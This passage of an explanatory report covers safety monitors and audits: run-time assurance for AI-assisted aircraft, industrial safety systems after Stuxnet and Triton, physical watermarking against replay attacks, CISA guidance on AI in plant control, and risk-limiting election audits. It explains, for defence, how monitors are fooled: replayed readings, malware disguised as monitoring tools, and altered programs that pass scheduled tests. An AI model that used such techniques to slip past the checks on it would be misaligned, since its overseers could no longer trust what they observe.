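Another project uses AI to rescue the pilot. In a test made public in February 2026, onboard AI helped the X-62A evade a simulated missile, according to AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026). Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares the project's aim with that of Auto GCAS. But Auto GCAS uses one fixed manoeuvre that engineers checked in advance, while an AI may propose a new one each time.

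Hobbs and colleagues explain how an unverified program can still provide the backup. A monitor checks every escape path that the program proposes, and the aircraft always keeps the last path that passed. Checking a path requires predicting what will happen along it, which is harder when the aircraft is avoiding a missile that steers towards it than when it is avoiding a mountain.

Safety pilots will not always be aboard. By September 2026 the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed fighter, had flown alongside F-35s (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*). An aircraft with no pilot aboard must rely more on automatic limits, especially if it loses contact with its operators.

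### Wrong models and wrong sensors

The mathematics guarantees safety only if the model of the vehicle is accurate. Suppose the road is wet, so the car's brakes slow it by only 3 metres per second squared instead of 5. The car needs 77 metres to stop, but the monitor still applies the brakes only 50 metres from the wall. The car hits the wall at nearly 13 metres per second, even though every part of the system worked as designed.

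Engineers can protect against this by planning for the worst plausible brakes, wind or sensor error. But a monitor that always assumes a wet road intervenes 27 metres too early on a dry one. In a system like Auto GCAS, intervening early could bring back the nuisance activations that lead pilots to turn it off.

A safety system can be dangerous if it acts on bad sensor data. Boeing fitted its 737 MAX airliner with software called MCAS, which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air was too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing everyone aboard.

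Boeing built MCAS to make the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s, not as a run-time assurance system. But it could act against the pilots' commands, so it needed similar safeguards. ASTM's standard requires the input manager to check all data for consistency. Comparing the two sensors would have shown that one was wrong, though not which one. Turning MCAS off would then have been reasonable, since pilots could fly the aircraft without it. With a third sensor, the computer could have rejected the reading that disagreed with the other two.

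Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar danger on the F-16, where a faulty navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Hardware and software tests therefore check the systems that supply its data, and Auto GCAS must not activate if any system it depends on has failed. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and limited how often and how strongly it could act.

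### Hazards outside the limits

A monitor protects only against the hazards that its designers have specified. Auto GCAS prevents collisions with the ground but not with other aircraft, so AFRL and its partners developed another system to prevent midair collisions. Combining the two is difficult because a dive that avoids another aircraft may fly the aircraft into the ground.

One solution is to build a single system that looks for a manoeuvre that avoids both the ground and forbidden areas. Hobbs and colleagues say this gives better results but costs more and takes longer. The alternative is to keep separate monitors and deal with the most urgent danger first. Separate monitors are easier to verify, but the aircraft might enter a forbidden area while climbing away from a hill.

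ASTM allows a claim of safety only for situations where the monitor can detect the problem and the recovery can fix it. If the monitor works in 95% of situations and the recovery in 90%, both may work in as few as 85%. Designers must work out this coverage before the aircraft flies and limit the system's use to it.

Some hazards are hard to express as a limit. Engineers can calculate whether an aircraft will hit a hill, but they have no comparably simple formula for determining whether a radar contact is hostile. An AI pilot could stay within every limit on height, speed and distance and still attack a friendly aircraft.

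The safety monitor also needs checking, which is another reason to keep it simple. If a simple controller can do the whole job, Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding run-time assurance, because the added parts can fail or be attacked. An intruder who could alter the terrain data or the monitor could make an aircraft pull up needlessly, or prevent it from pulling up when it should.

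## Industrial control systems after Stuxnet and Triton

Industrial control systems are the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and chemical reactors. A plant that could explode or release poison usually also has a separate safety system, which takes over when the process nears a dangerous limit. Engineers test safety systems on a schedule to find parts that have broken unnoticed. Two attacks, Stuxnet and Triton, showed that intruders can falsify what a plant's operators see and can reach the safety system. Scheduled tests are a poor defence against such attacks, so engineers have looked for other checks, such as comparing a plant's readings with values predicted from physics.

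### Controller, display and safety system

A *programmable logic controller* is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and operates valves, pumps and motors. In a water tank, for example, it reads the level, compares it with a target, and opens or closes the inlet valve. Operators watch the process on a screen, the *human-machine interface*, which shows levels, pressures and alarms. The screen usually gets its numbers from the controller, so operators who rely on it, like the Patriot crews, get their evidence from the system they are supervising.

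The safety system has its own sensors, controller and shut-off valves. If the pressure in a reactor passes a limit, the safety system cuts off the supply of chemicals, whatever the main controller is doing. Designers keep it separate from the main controller so that one fault can't disable both. But a plant may run for years without needing the safety system, and normal operation doesn't show whether that system still works.

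Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers found in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while the operators saw normal readings. Watching the screens more carefully would not have revealed the sabotage, because the readings came through the compromised system.

The Triton malware, found in 2017, reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. It disrupted the plant's operations, according to a December 2017 report cited by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense. An intruder in a safety system can shut a plant down needlessly, which is expensive, or stop the system from acting, which does no harm until the process goes wrong. An intruder who also has access to the main controller can make the process go wrong.

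### How often to test a safety system

The international standard IEC 61511 covers safety systems in chemical plants, refineries and similar sites. It requires periodic *proof tests*, in which engineers might simulate high pressure at a sensor and confirm that a valve closes. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* quotes the 2003 edition, which requires operators to set the frequency by calculating the average probability that the system will fail when the plant needs it. The 2016 edition has a similar rule.

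Let λ be the rate at which dangerous hidden faults occur, per hour, and *T* the number of hours between tests:

1. If the system worked at the last test, the probability that it has failed *t* hours later is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). When λ*t* is small, this is very nearly λ*t*.
2. The probability therefore climbs in a straight line, from 0 just after one test to λ*T* just before the next.
3. The average height of that line is λ*T*/2.

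Faults arise at a rate of λ and stay hidden for an average of *T*/2 hours before a test finds them, so multiplying the two gives the same answer.

Suppose that λ is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one dangerous fault in about 57 years. The standard sorts safety functions into *safety integrity levels* (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one below. *Effects on PFDavg Due to changes during the operational lifetime* (2021), a white paper from the safety-system maker Yokogawa, lists average failure probabilities of 0.01 to 0.1 for SIL 1, 0.001 to 0.01 for SIL 2, and 0.0001 to 0.001 for SIL 3.

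| Testing | Calculation | Average failure probability | Fails about once in | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 | 0.0088 | 114 demands | SIL 2 |
| Every three years | 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 26,280 / 2 | 0.026 | 38 demands | SIL 1 |
| Every year, plus self-diagnosis that finds 90% of faults | 2 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2 | 0.00088 | 1,140 demands | SIL 3 |

In the last row, the system tests itself continually, and only a tenth of the faults go undetected until the yearly test. This assumes that someone repairs the other 90% at once or stops the plant. If repairs took three days and the plant kept running unprotected, the failure probability would rise by 0.00013 to just over 0.001, and the system would drop to SIL 2.

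A low calculated probability of failure isn't enough for a system to qualify for a safety integrity level, because the standard also has rules on design and backup parts. The calculation must also cover the whole chain of sensor, controller and valve, any of which can fail.

Frequent testing has a price. Risknowlogy points out that a full test often means interrupting production. A cheaper option for valves is a *partial stroke test*, which moves the valve a little to show that it isn't stuck. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the example of a valve with 0.016 dangerous faults a year in a plant that stops only every four years. With full tests at those stops, the average failure probability is 0.016 × 4 / 2 = 0.032. Partial tests every three months can find the types of fault that make up 0.009 of the 0.016, so the sum becomes:

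0.009 × 0.25 / 2 + 0.007 × 4 / 2 ≈ 0.001 + 0.014 = 0.015

The partial tests halve the risk, but almost all of the remaining risk comes from faults they cannot detect, so switching to monthly partial tests would barely change the total.

Even a full test may miss some dangerous faults. Merten (2025), in *Safety*, writes that engineers often misunderstand or overlook *proof test coverage*, the share of these faults that a test finds. If the yearly test in the table found only 90% of them, and the rest stayed hidden until an overhaul after ten years, the average failure probability would be 0.017 instead of 0.0088. The system would fall from SIL 2 to SIL 1 even if engineers performed every yearly test.

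The failure rate is an estimate too, and proof tests help to check it. A guideline from SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, describes how oil and gas operators can recalculate failure rates from their own records and adjust the time between tests. An operator with 200 of the devices in the example should find three or four dangerous faults a year. If it finds ten, the real rate is probably higher than assumed, and it should test more often.

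### Why the calculation leaves out attackers

These calculations apply to parts that fail at random. Suppose a process exceeds its safe limit once every ten years, and the safety system has a 0.0088 probability of failing each time. An accident would then happen about once every 1,100 years. But this estimate is valid only if the two failures have independent causes. An attacker can cause both at once, in which case the estimate no longer holds.

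Other parts of the calculation fail for related reasons. A backup controller of the same model protects against a worn-out component, but the same attack may work on both controllers. Self-diagnosis runs on the machine that the attacker may have altered. An altered program might run correctly during the yearly proof test and malfunction afterwards.

Operators therefore need to check what software a controller is running as well as whether it works. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory written with other American agencies, recommends comparing the running program with a known good version, both with the manufacturer's tools and by eye. Backups need the same check, since restoring a tampered copy would bring the problem back. Some controllers have a physical switch that blocks remote changes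 to the program. The advisory tells operators to check the program before turning the switch, because otherwise they may lock in the attacker's version.

### Checking readings against physics

Another approach is to check whether the readings are physically consistent with each other. If a tank has a floor area of 10 square metres, and 0.2 cubic metres more water flows in than out each minute, the level should rise by 2 centimetres a minute. A reading that rises by 5 centimetres a minute points to a leaking valve, a bad sensor or a falsified reading.

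A computer can do this for every reading. Take a tank whose controller corrects the level once a minute. The level meter is accurate, but unpredictable changes in the flow shift the level by about σ = 1 millimetre a minute (one standard deviation). The test has four steps:

1. Predict the next reading from the current one and the command that the controller has just given.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual reading to get the error, *r*.
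3. Add up *r*²/σ² over the last ten readings and call the total *g*.
4. Raise an alarm if *g* is above a threshold.

When nothing is wrong, each term averages 1, so *g* averages 10. If the errors follow a bell curve, *g* exceeds 23.2 only 1% of the time, so 23.2 is a possible threshold. A single reading off by 5 millimetres adds 25, enough to set off the alarm. For a plant with many sensors, engineers use the same test in matrix form, *g* = Σ *r*ᵀ*P*⁻¹*r*, where *r* is the list of errors at one moment and *P* describes how large they usually are and how they vary together.

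The test works only as well as the model. If the model omits a pipe that drains the tank every night, the test will raise an alarm every night. An attacker who understands the plant can also invent readings that fit the model. An easier way to fool the test is to record real readings while the plant is running normally and play them back later. This *replay attack* needs no knowledge of the physics, because the recorded readings already fit the model.

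### A secret signal in the commands

The control engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli studied replay attacks in 2009, and their work is associated with a remedy called a *physical watermark*. The controller adds a small, secret random amount to each command. The real plant responds to these changes, whereas a recording shows the plant's response to old ones.

In the tank, let Δ be the random change that the controller adds this minute, with standard deviation *s*. A genuine reading includes the effect of Δ, which the detector knows about and can subtract, so the error is still about 1 millimetre. A replayed reading includes the effect of an old change, Δ′. The detector subtracts the wrong amount, and the error gains an extra Δ′ − Δ. Since the two changes are unrelated, their variances add:

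average of *r*²/σ² during a replay = 1 + 2*s*²/σ²

The watermark also disturbs the tank. Suppose the controller corrects a fraction *K* of the level's distance *x* from its target each minute. The next minute's distance is then (1 − *K*)*x* plus the chance disturbance plus Δ. The level's long-run variance is (σ² + *s*²) / (1 − (1 − *K*)²), so the watermark multiplies it by 1 + *s*²/σ² for any stable *K*.

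The table shows the trade-off for σ = 1 millimetre and a threshold of 23.2:

| Watermark *s* (mm) | Average of *r*²/σ² during a replay | Chance of an alarm within ten replayed readings | Increase in the level's usual swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | none |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 3 | 65% | 41% |
| 2 | 9 | 99% | 124% |

Without a watermark, the alarm goes off no more often during a replay than during normal operation. A strong watermark catches nearly every replay within ten minutes but more than doubles the swings in level. Larger swings may be harmless in a storage tank but unacceptable in a reactor that has to stay within a degree of its target temperature. The watermark's constant small adjustments could also wear out valves.

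False alarms also limit the method. A detector that checks each block of ten readings makes 144 checks a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about 1.4 false alarms a day for one tank, or 72 for a site with 50 tanks. Raising the threshold to 35.6 cuts this to less than one a day for the whole site. With the 1-millimetre watermark, each check then has only a 29% chance of catching a replay, but six checks in an hour have a combined chance of 88%. A site can therefore reduce false alarms by accepting slower detection, provided that the process can't do serious damage within an hour.

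Later research tries to improve the trade-off between attack detection and control performance. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, choose the signal by optimising this trade-off. When the plant's exact behaviour is unknown, their procedure gradually approaches the best signal. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, describe an algorithm that learns the plant's behaviour while it runs, and prove that the resulting watermark converges to the best one. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) replaces the added noise with feedback at random delays, and also evaluates detection and control performance. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) extends watermarking to machines that move continuously between digital commands.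 It plots detections against false alarms for a four-rotor drone and shows how the curve changes with the time between readings.

A watermark protects against someone who can falsify readings but doesn't know the secret signal. If the controller generates the signal, an intruder who has taken over the controller can read it. A separate device would have to generate the signal and run the detector, and that device would also need protection.

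### Sensors that bypass the controller

A less mathematical remedy is to measure the process without going through the controller, for example with a second level gauge wired directly to its own display. In 1980, SAC's officers could dismiss NORAD's false missile counts partly because they received satellite data directly, and a separate gauge gives plant operators the same advantage.

It helps if the extra sensor measures something different. A motor's electric current shows whether a pump is working, and vibration shows whether a machine is spinning too fast. An attacker would have to falsify all of these readings consistently. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight other agencies in seven countries, similarly proposes that plants using AI train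 staff to check its output against vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses.

A simple dial on a pipe is hard to alter remotely, but someone has to be on site to read it. Many sites, such as the substations that connect wind and solar farms to the grid, typically run unstaffed.

### Attacks on energy and water sites

On 29 December 2025, during snow and freezing weather, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers. Grid companies could no longer communicate with the farms or control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team. At the power plant, security software blocked a program designed to destroy data. Investigators found signs of suspicious activity there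 going back months but could not confirm that one group was behind all of it.

According to the report, some of the farms' controllers could also verify the digital signature on new software, which shows whether it comes from the manufacturer. This feature was off by default, and none of the affected sites had enabled it. A flaw that the manufacturer later fixed might have let the intruders bypass the check even if it had been on. The intruders also reset the devices that guarded the farms' networks, and investigators could not recover complete logs from any of them. Copies of the logs stored elsewhere would have been better evidence.

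A smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, was attacked in the same month. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), the attack stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system. The operators reacted quickly and the heating stayed on, but finding out how the intruders had got in took more than three months. They had come through a private mobile network whose settings let any device on it contact any other, and CERT Polska found the same settings in common use in Poland. In July 2026, weeks before CERT Polska's report came out, the FBI advisory listed private mobile networks among the ways to isolate controllers. That can still be good advice, but the operator has to check that the network keeps devices apart.

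In the United States, Iranian-affiliated intruders have disrupted controllers at water, energy and government sites since at least March 2026, according to the FBI advisory. As with Stuxnet, operators' displays showed false data. The intruders also disabled shutdown and alarm instructions, so equipment could become unsafe without warning. At one site, the altered program kept the equipment working but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. Comparing the program with a trusted copy could have exposed the change, but checking only that the controller was doing its normal job would not have.

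Attackers have since moved closer to Triton's approach of targeting safety systems. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) describes a new campaign by an Iran-linked group that had compromised at least 75 devices in 2023. Unit 42 is the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, Geller (2026) reports that the group used to deface monitoring computers and now sabotages computers used for safety processes. Its targets include water and energy companies in the United States and Britain.

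Most of the known damage has been limited. An attack blamed on Iran-linked hackers shut down a small British generator for four days in July 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). The government said the wider energy system was never at risk. Newsday reports that officials have linked Russia to a 2025 attack on a Swedish heating plant and another that affected the flow of water from a Norwegian dam. An attack on a Danish water company in 2024 left some houses without water.

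Attackers can also pose as the people doing the checking. In August 2026, NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) urged operators to check that their controllers were up to date, had strong access controls and, where possible, were disconnected from the internet. WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026), a summary for water companies, reported that the attackers were using AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The disguise is clever because real monitoring tools have good reason to contact controllers all day.

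### AI in operational technology

*Operational technology* means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. In December 2025, CISA and its partners published joint guidance on using AI in these systems. It describes predictive models that run close to the machinery, for instance to spot early signs of a fault. Large language models mostly run on office networks. The agencies write that these language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they are unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

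For AI that influences a physical process, the guidance recommends several safeguards:

- Operators should limit the AI's control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions, because problems can escalate before anyone notices.
- They should set thresholds at which the plant goes back to ordinary automation or manual control.
- The plant should send data out to the AI, so that the AI needs no permanent connection into the control network.
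- Logs should record the AI's decisions under an identity of its own, separate from those of people and other machines.

The fallback thresholds resemble those used in run-time assurance for aircraft. However, under the guidance each operator chooses its own, and for many industrial processes nobody has worked out the safe limits as carefully as engineers did for the F-16.

The agencies also tell operators to compare an AI system's false alarm rate with how often real faults occur, since false alarms can easily outnumber real ones when faults are rare. One of their examples is a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, which they warn could lead engineers to replace equipment too early. A quick inspection after each alarm would cost much less than a needless replacement.

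The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge large gaps. International technical standards for AI deal mainly with office systems, and AI may not meet the safety standards that industrial plants require. The agencies call it an open question whether tools that explain an AI's decisions are good enough for this setting. Without a good explanation, an engineer can still check the AI's conclusion against a separate sensor, but may not be able to predict when the AI will next be wrong.

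Returning to manual control also requires staff who know how to do it. The guidance warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose those skills, and recommends training to maintain them. At the smaller Polish plant, operators kept the outage short by responding quickly, months before anyone knew how the attack had worked.

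## Vote-counting machines and risk-limiting audits

In a risk-limiting audit of an election, people examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won, or until they have counted every ballot by hand. Officials can audit the result after the election instead of monitoring the machines, because a wrong count does no lasting harm if they correct it before anyone takes office. They also don't need to find out whether the machines' software can be trusted. By contrast, a chemical plant's operators need to know what software their controllers are running, because a bad command can do damage at once.

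The US Department of Homeland Security designated election systems as critical infrastructure in January 2017, after Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. The designation gave state and local officials priority for federal help with cybersecurity but left them in charge of elections.

### Software independence

A voting machine has to keep each vote secret, resist attack and count accurately. These aims conflict, and software that tries to meet them all becomes too complicated for anyone to prove correct. To get around this problem, Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed the idea of a *software-independent* voting system, in which an undetected software error cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome of an election. The software may still count wrongly, but any miscount that changes the outcome must leave evidence that someone could find.

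Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, offers the maxim "Verify the election results, not the voting system." He suggests considering whether an adversary who can secretly replace all the software could change the winner without fear of detection. The adversary could do this on a paperless touchscreen machine, because the software writes the only record of the votes. If voters fill in paper ballots and a scanner counts them, the adversary could not, because a hand count would expose the false total. Officials could also use the paper to correct the result without holding the election again, which Rivest calls *strong* software independence.

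Rivest considers the alternatives inadequate. Officials can cast test votes on a machine during an election, but an accomplice among the real voters could signal to a malicious program when it is safe to cheat. Officials can also check that the machine is running the certified software, but that software may contain errors. Some cryptographic systems offer another solution besides paper. The voter takes home a coded receipt that helps show whether the system recorded the vote correctly, without revealing whom the voter chose.

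The voluntary federal guidelines for voting machines now call for software independence in new systems. According to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, Louisiana is the only state that still uses electronic voting machines without a paper trail.

### The audit step by step

Paper makes it possible to detect a wrong result, but someone still has to look at it. Many states check a fixed share of ballots or precincts. California law, for example, has required each county to hand-count 1% of its precincts. A fixed share can be far more than officials need after a landslide and far too little after a close race. A risk-limiting audit instead adjusts the amount of checking to the margin and to what the auditors find. Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe the procedure in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*:

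1. *Keep the paper safe.* Officials store the ballots securely and check that nobody has added, removed or altered any.
2. *Write a ballot manifest.* This is a list of every batch of ballots, where it is and how many ballots it holds. The total should match the number of ballots in the election results.
3. *Fix the machine's records.* If auditors plan to compare paper with the machine's records, they first check that those records add up to the announced totals. Publishing the records at this point lets anyone see whether they change later.
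4. *Roll dice in public.* The digits form a *seed*, the starting number for a published formula that produces a long list of random-looking numbers. Anyone who knows the seed can run the formula and get the same list.
5. *Find the ballots.* Suppose that the manifest lists three batches of 230, 312 and 280 ballots. If the formula gives the number 254, the auditors take the 24th ballot from the second batch.
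6. *Read them by eye.* People decide what each voter intended. Depending on the method, they compare their reading with the machine's or simply tally the votes.
7. *Stop or continue.* If the evidence is strong enough, the audit ends. Otherwise the auditors draw more ballots, and they may end up counting all of them. A full hand count replaces the machine's result.

A cheat who knew in advance which ballots the auditors would examine could leave those alone and falsify the rest. To prevent this, Colorado selects the ballots at random, using a seed produced by rolling 20 ten-sided dice (Colorado Department of State, *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election*, 2025). There are 100 billion billion possible seeds, so nobody can prepare for them all.

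Merced County, California, used the method in November 2011 for a mayoral race with a margin of 194 votes. The voting system could not report how it had read each ballot, so the county photographed all 7,120 ballots, and a doctoral student named Kai Wang wrote software to read the images. Wang's program found the same winner, with a margin of 192 votes. The four people present each contributed two digits to the seed, and the auditors compared 198 ballots with Wang's results. All 198 matched. Nobody had to trust either program, because both had named the same winner, and if that winner had been wrong, the sample would probably have shown it.

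### What the risk limit means

The *risk limit* is the maximum chance that the audit will stop without a full hand count when that count would show a different winner. With a 5% risk limit, a wrong outcome has at least a 95% chance of triggering a full hand count, whatever caused the error. The chance is usually higher because the limit describes the worst case.

The risk limit is the maximum chance that an audit will fail to correct a wrong reported outcome, though people often mistake it for the chance that the final result is wrong. If, hypothetically, one reported outcome in 100 were wrong, a 5% risk limit would mean that at most one outcome in 2,000 was both wrong and left uncorrected. An audit won't overturn a correct outcome, because it can change the winner only through a full hand count.

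The calculation also assumes that the paper records are correct. *Auditing Elections* defines an outcome as incorrect only if a full hand count of the paper records would find a different winner, so the risk limit gives no protection if the records themselves are wrong.

### How many ballots to check

The number of ballots auditors need to check depends on the margin and on whether they can use the machine's record of each ballot. In a *comparison audit*, they compare their own reading of each sampled ballot with the machine's. In a *ballot-polling audit*, they tally the votes in the sample and see whether the reported winner is ahead.

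For a comparison audit, suppose the reported margin is 5% of all ballots cast, but the reported winner actually lost:

1. The machine's errors must have shifted the margin by at least 5% of the ballots.
2. The worst possible error on one ballot turns a vote for the loser into a vote for the winner, which shifts the margin by two votes. At least 2.5% of ballots must therefore contain an error.
3. The chance that a randomly chosen ballot has no error is then at most 97.5%. The chance that 119 in a row have none is 0.975¹¹⁹, or just under 5%.

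So 119 ballots would be enough if auditors always found perfect agreement. The usual rule adds a few more to allow for errors in the sample. Lindeman and Stark give the sample size for a 10% risk limit as 4.8 divided by the margin. For a 5% limit, their method gives 6.2 divided by the margin, or 125 ballots in this example.

Ballot polling is slower because a vote for the loser is not an error. Even in an honest election with a 5% margin, 47.5% of the votes go to the loser. Auditors can keep a running score:

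1. Start with a score of 1. Multiply it by 1.05 for each vote for the reported winner and by 0.95 for each vote for the loser.
2. If the two candidates had really tied, the average multiplier would be exactly 1. The score would then have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, and less if the reported winner had lost. Stopping at 20 therefore gives a 5% risk limit.
3. If the reported result is right, the logarithm of the score grows by about *m*²/2 per ballot on average, where *m* is the margin. For a 5% margin this is 0.00125.
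4. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the auditors need roughly 3 / 0.00125 = 2,400 ballots.

In general, for a risk limit α, ballot polling needs about 2 ln(1/α)/*m*² ballots. The table shows both methods at a 5% risk limit, for two candidates and no errors in the comparison sample:

| Margin | Comparison audit | Ballot polling (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 | 150 |
| 10% | 63 | 600 |
| 5% | 125 | 2,400 |
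| 1% | 623 | 60,000 |

Halving the margin doubles the number of ballots a comparison audit needs and quadruples the number ballot polling needs. But ballot polling requires nothing from the machine except the reported winner, while a comparison audit requires a record of how the machine read each ballot and a way to match that record to the paper. Older systems lack these, and such records can also threaten ballot secrecy.

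Errors in a comparison sample make the audit longer. At a 10% risk limit and a 5% margin, the audit can end after 96 ballots if they all match the machine's records. If the machine counted a vote for the winner on a ballot that a person reads as having votes for two candidates, the auditors must check 28 more. If it gave the winner a vote that belonged to the loser, they must check 140 more. Voters' untidy marks explain some of the smaller errors, but a working machine should almost never switch a vote from one candidate to another.

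The number of ballots a risk-limiting audit must sample depends little on the size of the electorate. In 2008, Californians cast 13.7 million ballots for president, and Barack Obama reportedly received 61.1% of the vote. Lindeman and Stark calculate that a sample of roughly 97 ballots could have confirmed his win there at a 10% risk limit.

### Colorado in 2017 and Georgia in 2020

Colorado authorised trials of risk-limiting audits in 2009 and held its first in Arapahoe County in 2013. In 2017 it carried out the first statewide risk-limiting audit, MIT Election Lab reports, and has continued to hold them after statewide elections. Members of both parties carry out the audits. In 2025, Boulder County's audit board had six Republicans and six Democrats, according to the county's *Official Results for the 2025 Coordinated Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit* (2025). If the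 first sample is not convincing, Colorado can hold as many further rounds as it needs or order a full recount, The Colorado Sun reports.

Georgia's first statewide audit, in November 2020, became a hand count of every vote in the presidential race. *Statewide audit results reaffirm Biden winner in Georgia* (Scanlan, 2020) reported that the audit confirmed Joe Biden's victory. The state's audit report put Biden ahead by 12,284 votes, 496 fewer than before the audit, as quoted in *Trump Campaign Disputes Georgia Hand Count Audit* on the Skagit Republicans' local party website.

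The original lead of 12,780 votes, about 0.26% of nearly five million, was small enough to make sampling hard. At a 5% risk limit, ballot polling would have needed roughly 900,000 ballots on average. A comparison audit would have needed only about 2,400, but the auditors would have had to match the machine's record of each one to the corresponding paper ballot.

Georgia's hand-counted totals in 2020 did not replace the reported ones. According to Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws*, it is still unclear whether an audit in the state can change an official result. This is a serious gap, because discovering that the reported winner is wrong protects nobody unless officials then correct the result. Nobody had to settle the question in 2020 because the same candidate won both counts.

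### The November 2026 elections

By the summer of 2026, seven states required risk-limiting audits by law: Colorado, Georgia, Maryland, Nevada, Rhode Island, Texas and Virginia. *Risk Limiting Audits Required* (2026), by the research group MAP, lists nine more that allowed, were piloting or otherwise conducted them.

Secretary of State Jena Griswold announced that the audit of Colorado's 2026 midterm election, in which voters cast nearly 2.74 million ballots, had found no discrepancies, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026).

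WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) describes how Georgia's record 20 audits after the 2026 midterms began with randomly chosen state employees rolling dice. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that the audits confirmed the results at a 5% risk limit. They covered statewide races and all 14 of the state's congressional races. Auditors made 1,539,171 comparisons, counting a ballot once for each race checked on it, and 99.98% matched. Some of the roughly 300 discrepancies may be mistakes by the people counting.

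Georgia's auditors examined 1,050,204 ballots because they compared whole batches instead of individual ballots. The 600 batches held about 1,750 ballots each. Batches are easier to find than single ballots, but counting them is inefficient. Lindeman and Stark note that auditors can learn almost as much from 100 random ballots as from 100 entire precincts.

Texas began its first mandatory audit in mid-November. The audited races included the US Senate election, which Democrat James Talarico won by about 1.19 million votes, or 12 percentage points. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) describes the same public roll of 20 dice, followed by a hand review of the selected ballots in the counties.

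### Is a sample enough?

Lara Logan, a former CBS correspondent, called the Texas audit "worse than useless" because it looked at only a sample of the votes. Joe Oltmann, a conservative podcaster, wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit" and demanded a hand count of the whole race.

If Talarico had really lost, the machines would have had to misread at least 6% of the ballots, or nearly 600,000. At a 5% risk limit, a comparison audit of 52 randomly chosen ballots would probably expose errors on that scale, while a ballot-polling audit would need about 420 on average. A full hand count would give a more exact total, but it would cost much more and add little certainty about who won.

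The critics' other demands have more merit. Oltmann also asked the state to publish every record of who had custody of the ballots, and the audit's designers agree that the audit depends on sound custody. Logan wanted officials to check whether the voters were citizens. The Trump campaign similarly complained in 2020 that Georgia's hand count did not include signature matching. A risk-limiting audit cannot settle such disputes, because it checks only whether the machines counted the ballots correctly. Officials have to check eligibility separately, mostly before they accept a ballot.

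Officials also learn little from an audit about races they did not select. A configuration error might affect one local contest but not the race for governor. Before 2026, Georgia law required audits of only the top race and one other. A new law added several federal and statewide offices, but most local races are still audited only if a county chooses to include them.

### When the paper is wrong

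If someone slips forged ballots into the boxes before the scanners count them, the machine's records will match the paper, and the audit can confirm the wrong winner. Lindeman and Stark warn that without convincing evidence that the ballots are intact, a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater". They recommend a separate *compliance audit* of how officials have stored and tracked the paper. Georgia, for instance, requires a log of the seal numbers on ballot containers before and after the count.

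Officials can also compare the number of ballots with the number of people who signed in to vote. Rivest points out that if officials record sign-ins only on a computer, they again have to trust a computer's software.

Printed ballots are harder to protect. A *ballot-marking device* is a touchscreen computer that prints the voter's choices on paper, which a scanner then counts. If the device prints the wrong name, the scanner and the auditors will read that name, and only the voter could have caught the error. Rivest still classes these devices as software-independent, but he assumes enough voters check the printout.

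Researchers at the University of Michigan tested whether voters notice errors on their printed ballots by running a mock election with devices they had altered to print errors. Few participants reported a problem to a poll worker. Verified Voting similarly warns that voters may not check the printed record that some touchscreen machines show behind a plastic window.

Even when some voters complain, officials may not recognise an attack. In a race with a million ballots and a 1% margin, devices could reverse the result by switching just over 5,000 votes. If one affected voter in ten complains (an invented rate), officials receive about 500 complaints. With 1,000 polling places, that is one complaint for every two places, and each looks like a voter's mistake in touching the wrong name. Even if officials do recognise the attack, a hand count will not recover the true result, because the paper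 contains the false votes, and they may have to hold the election again.

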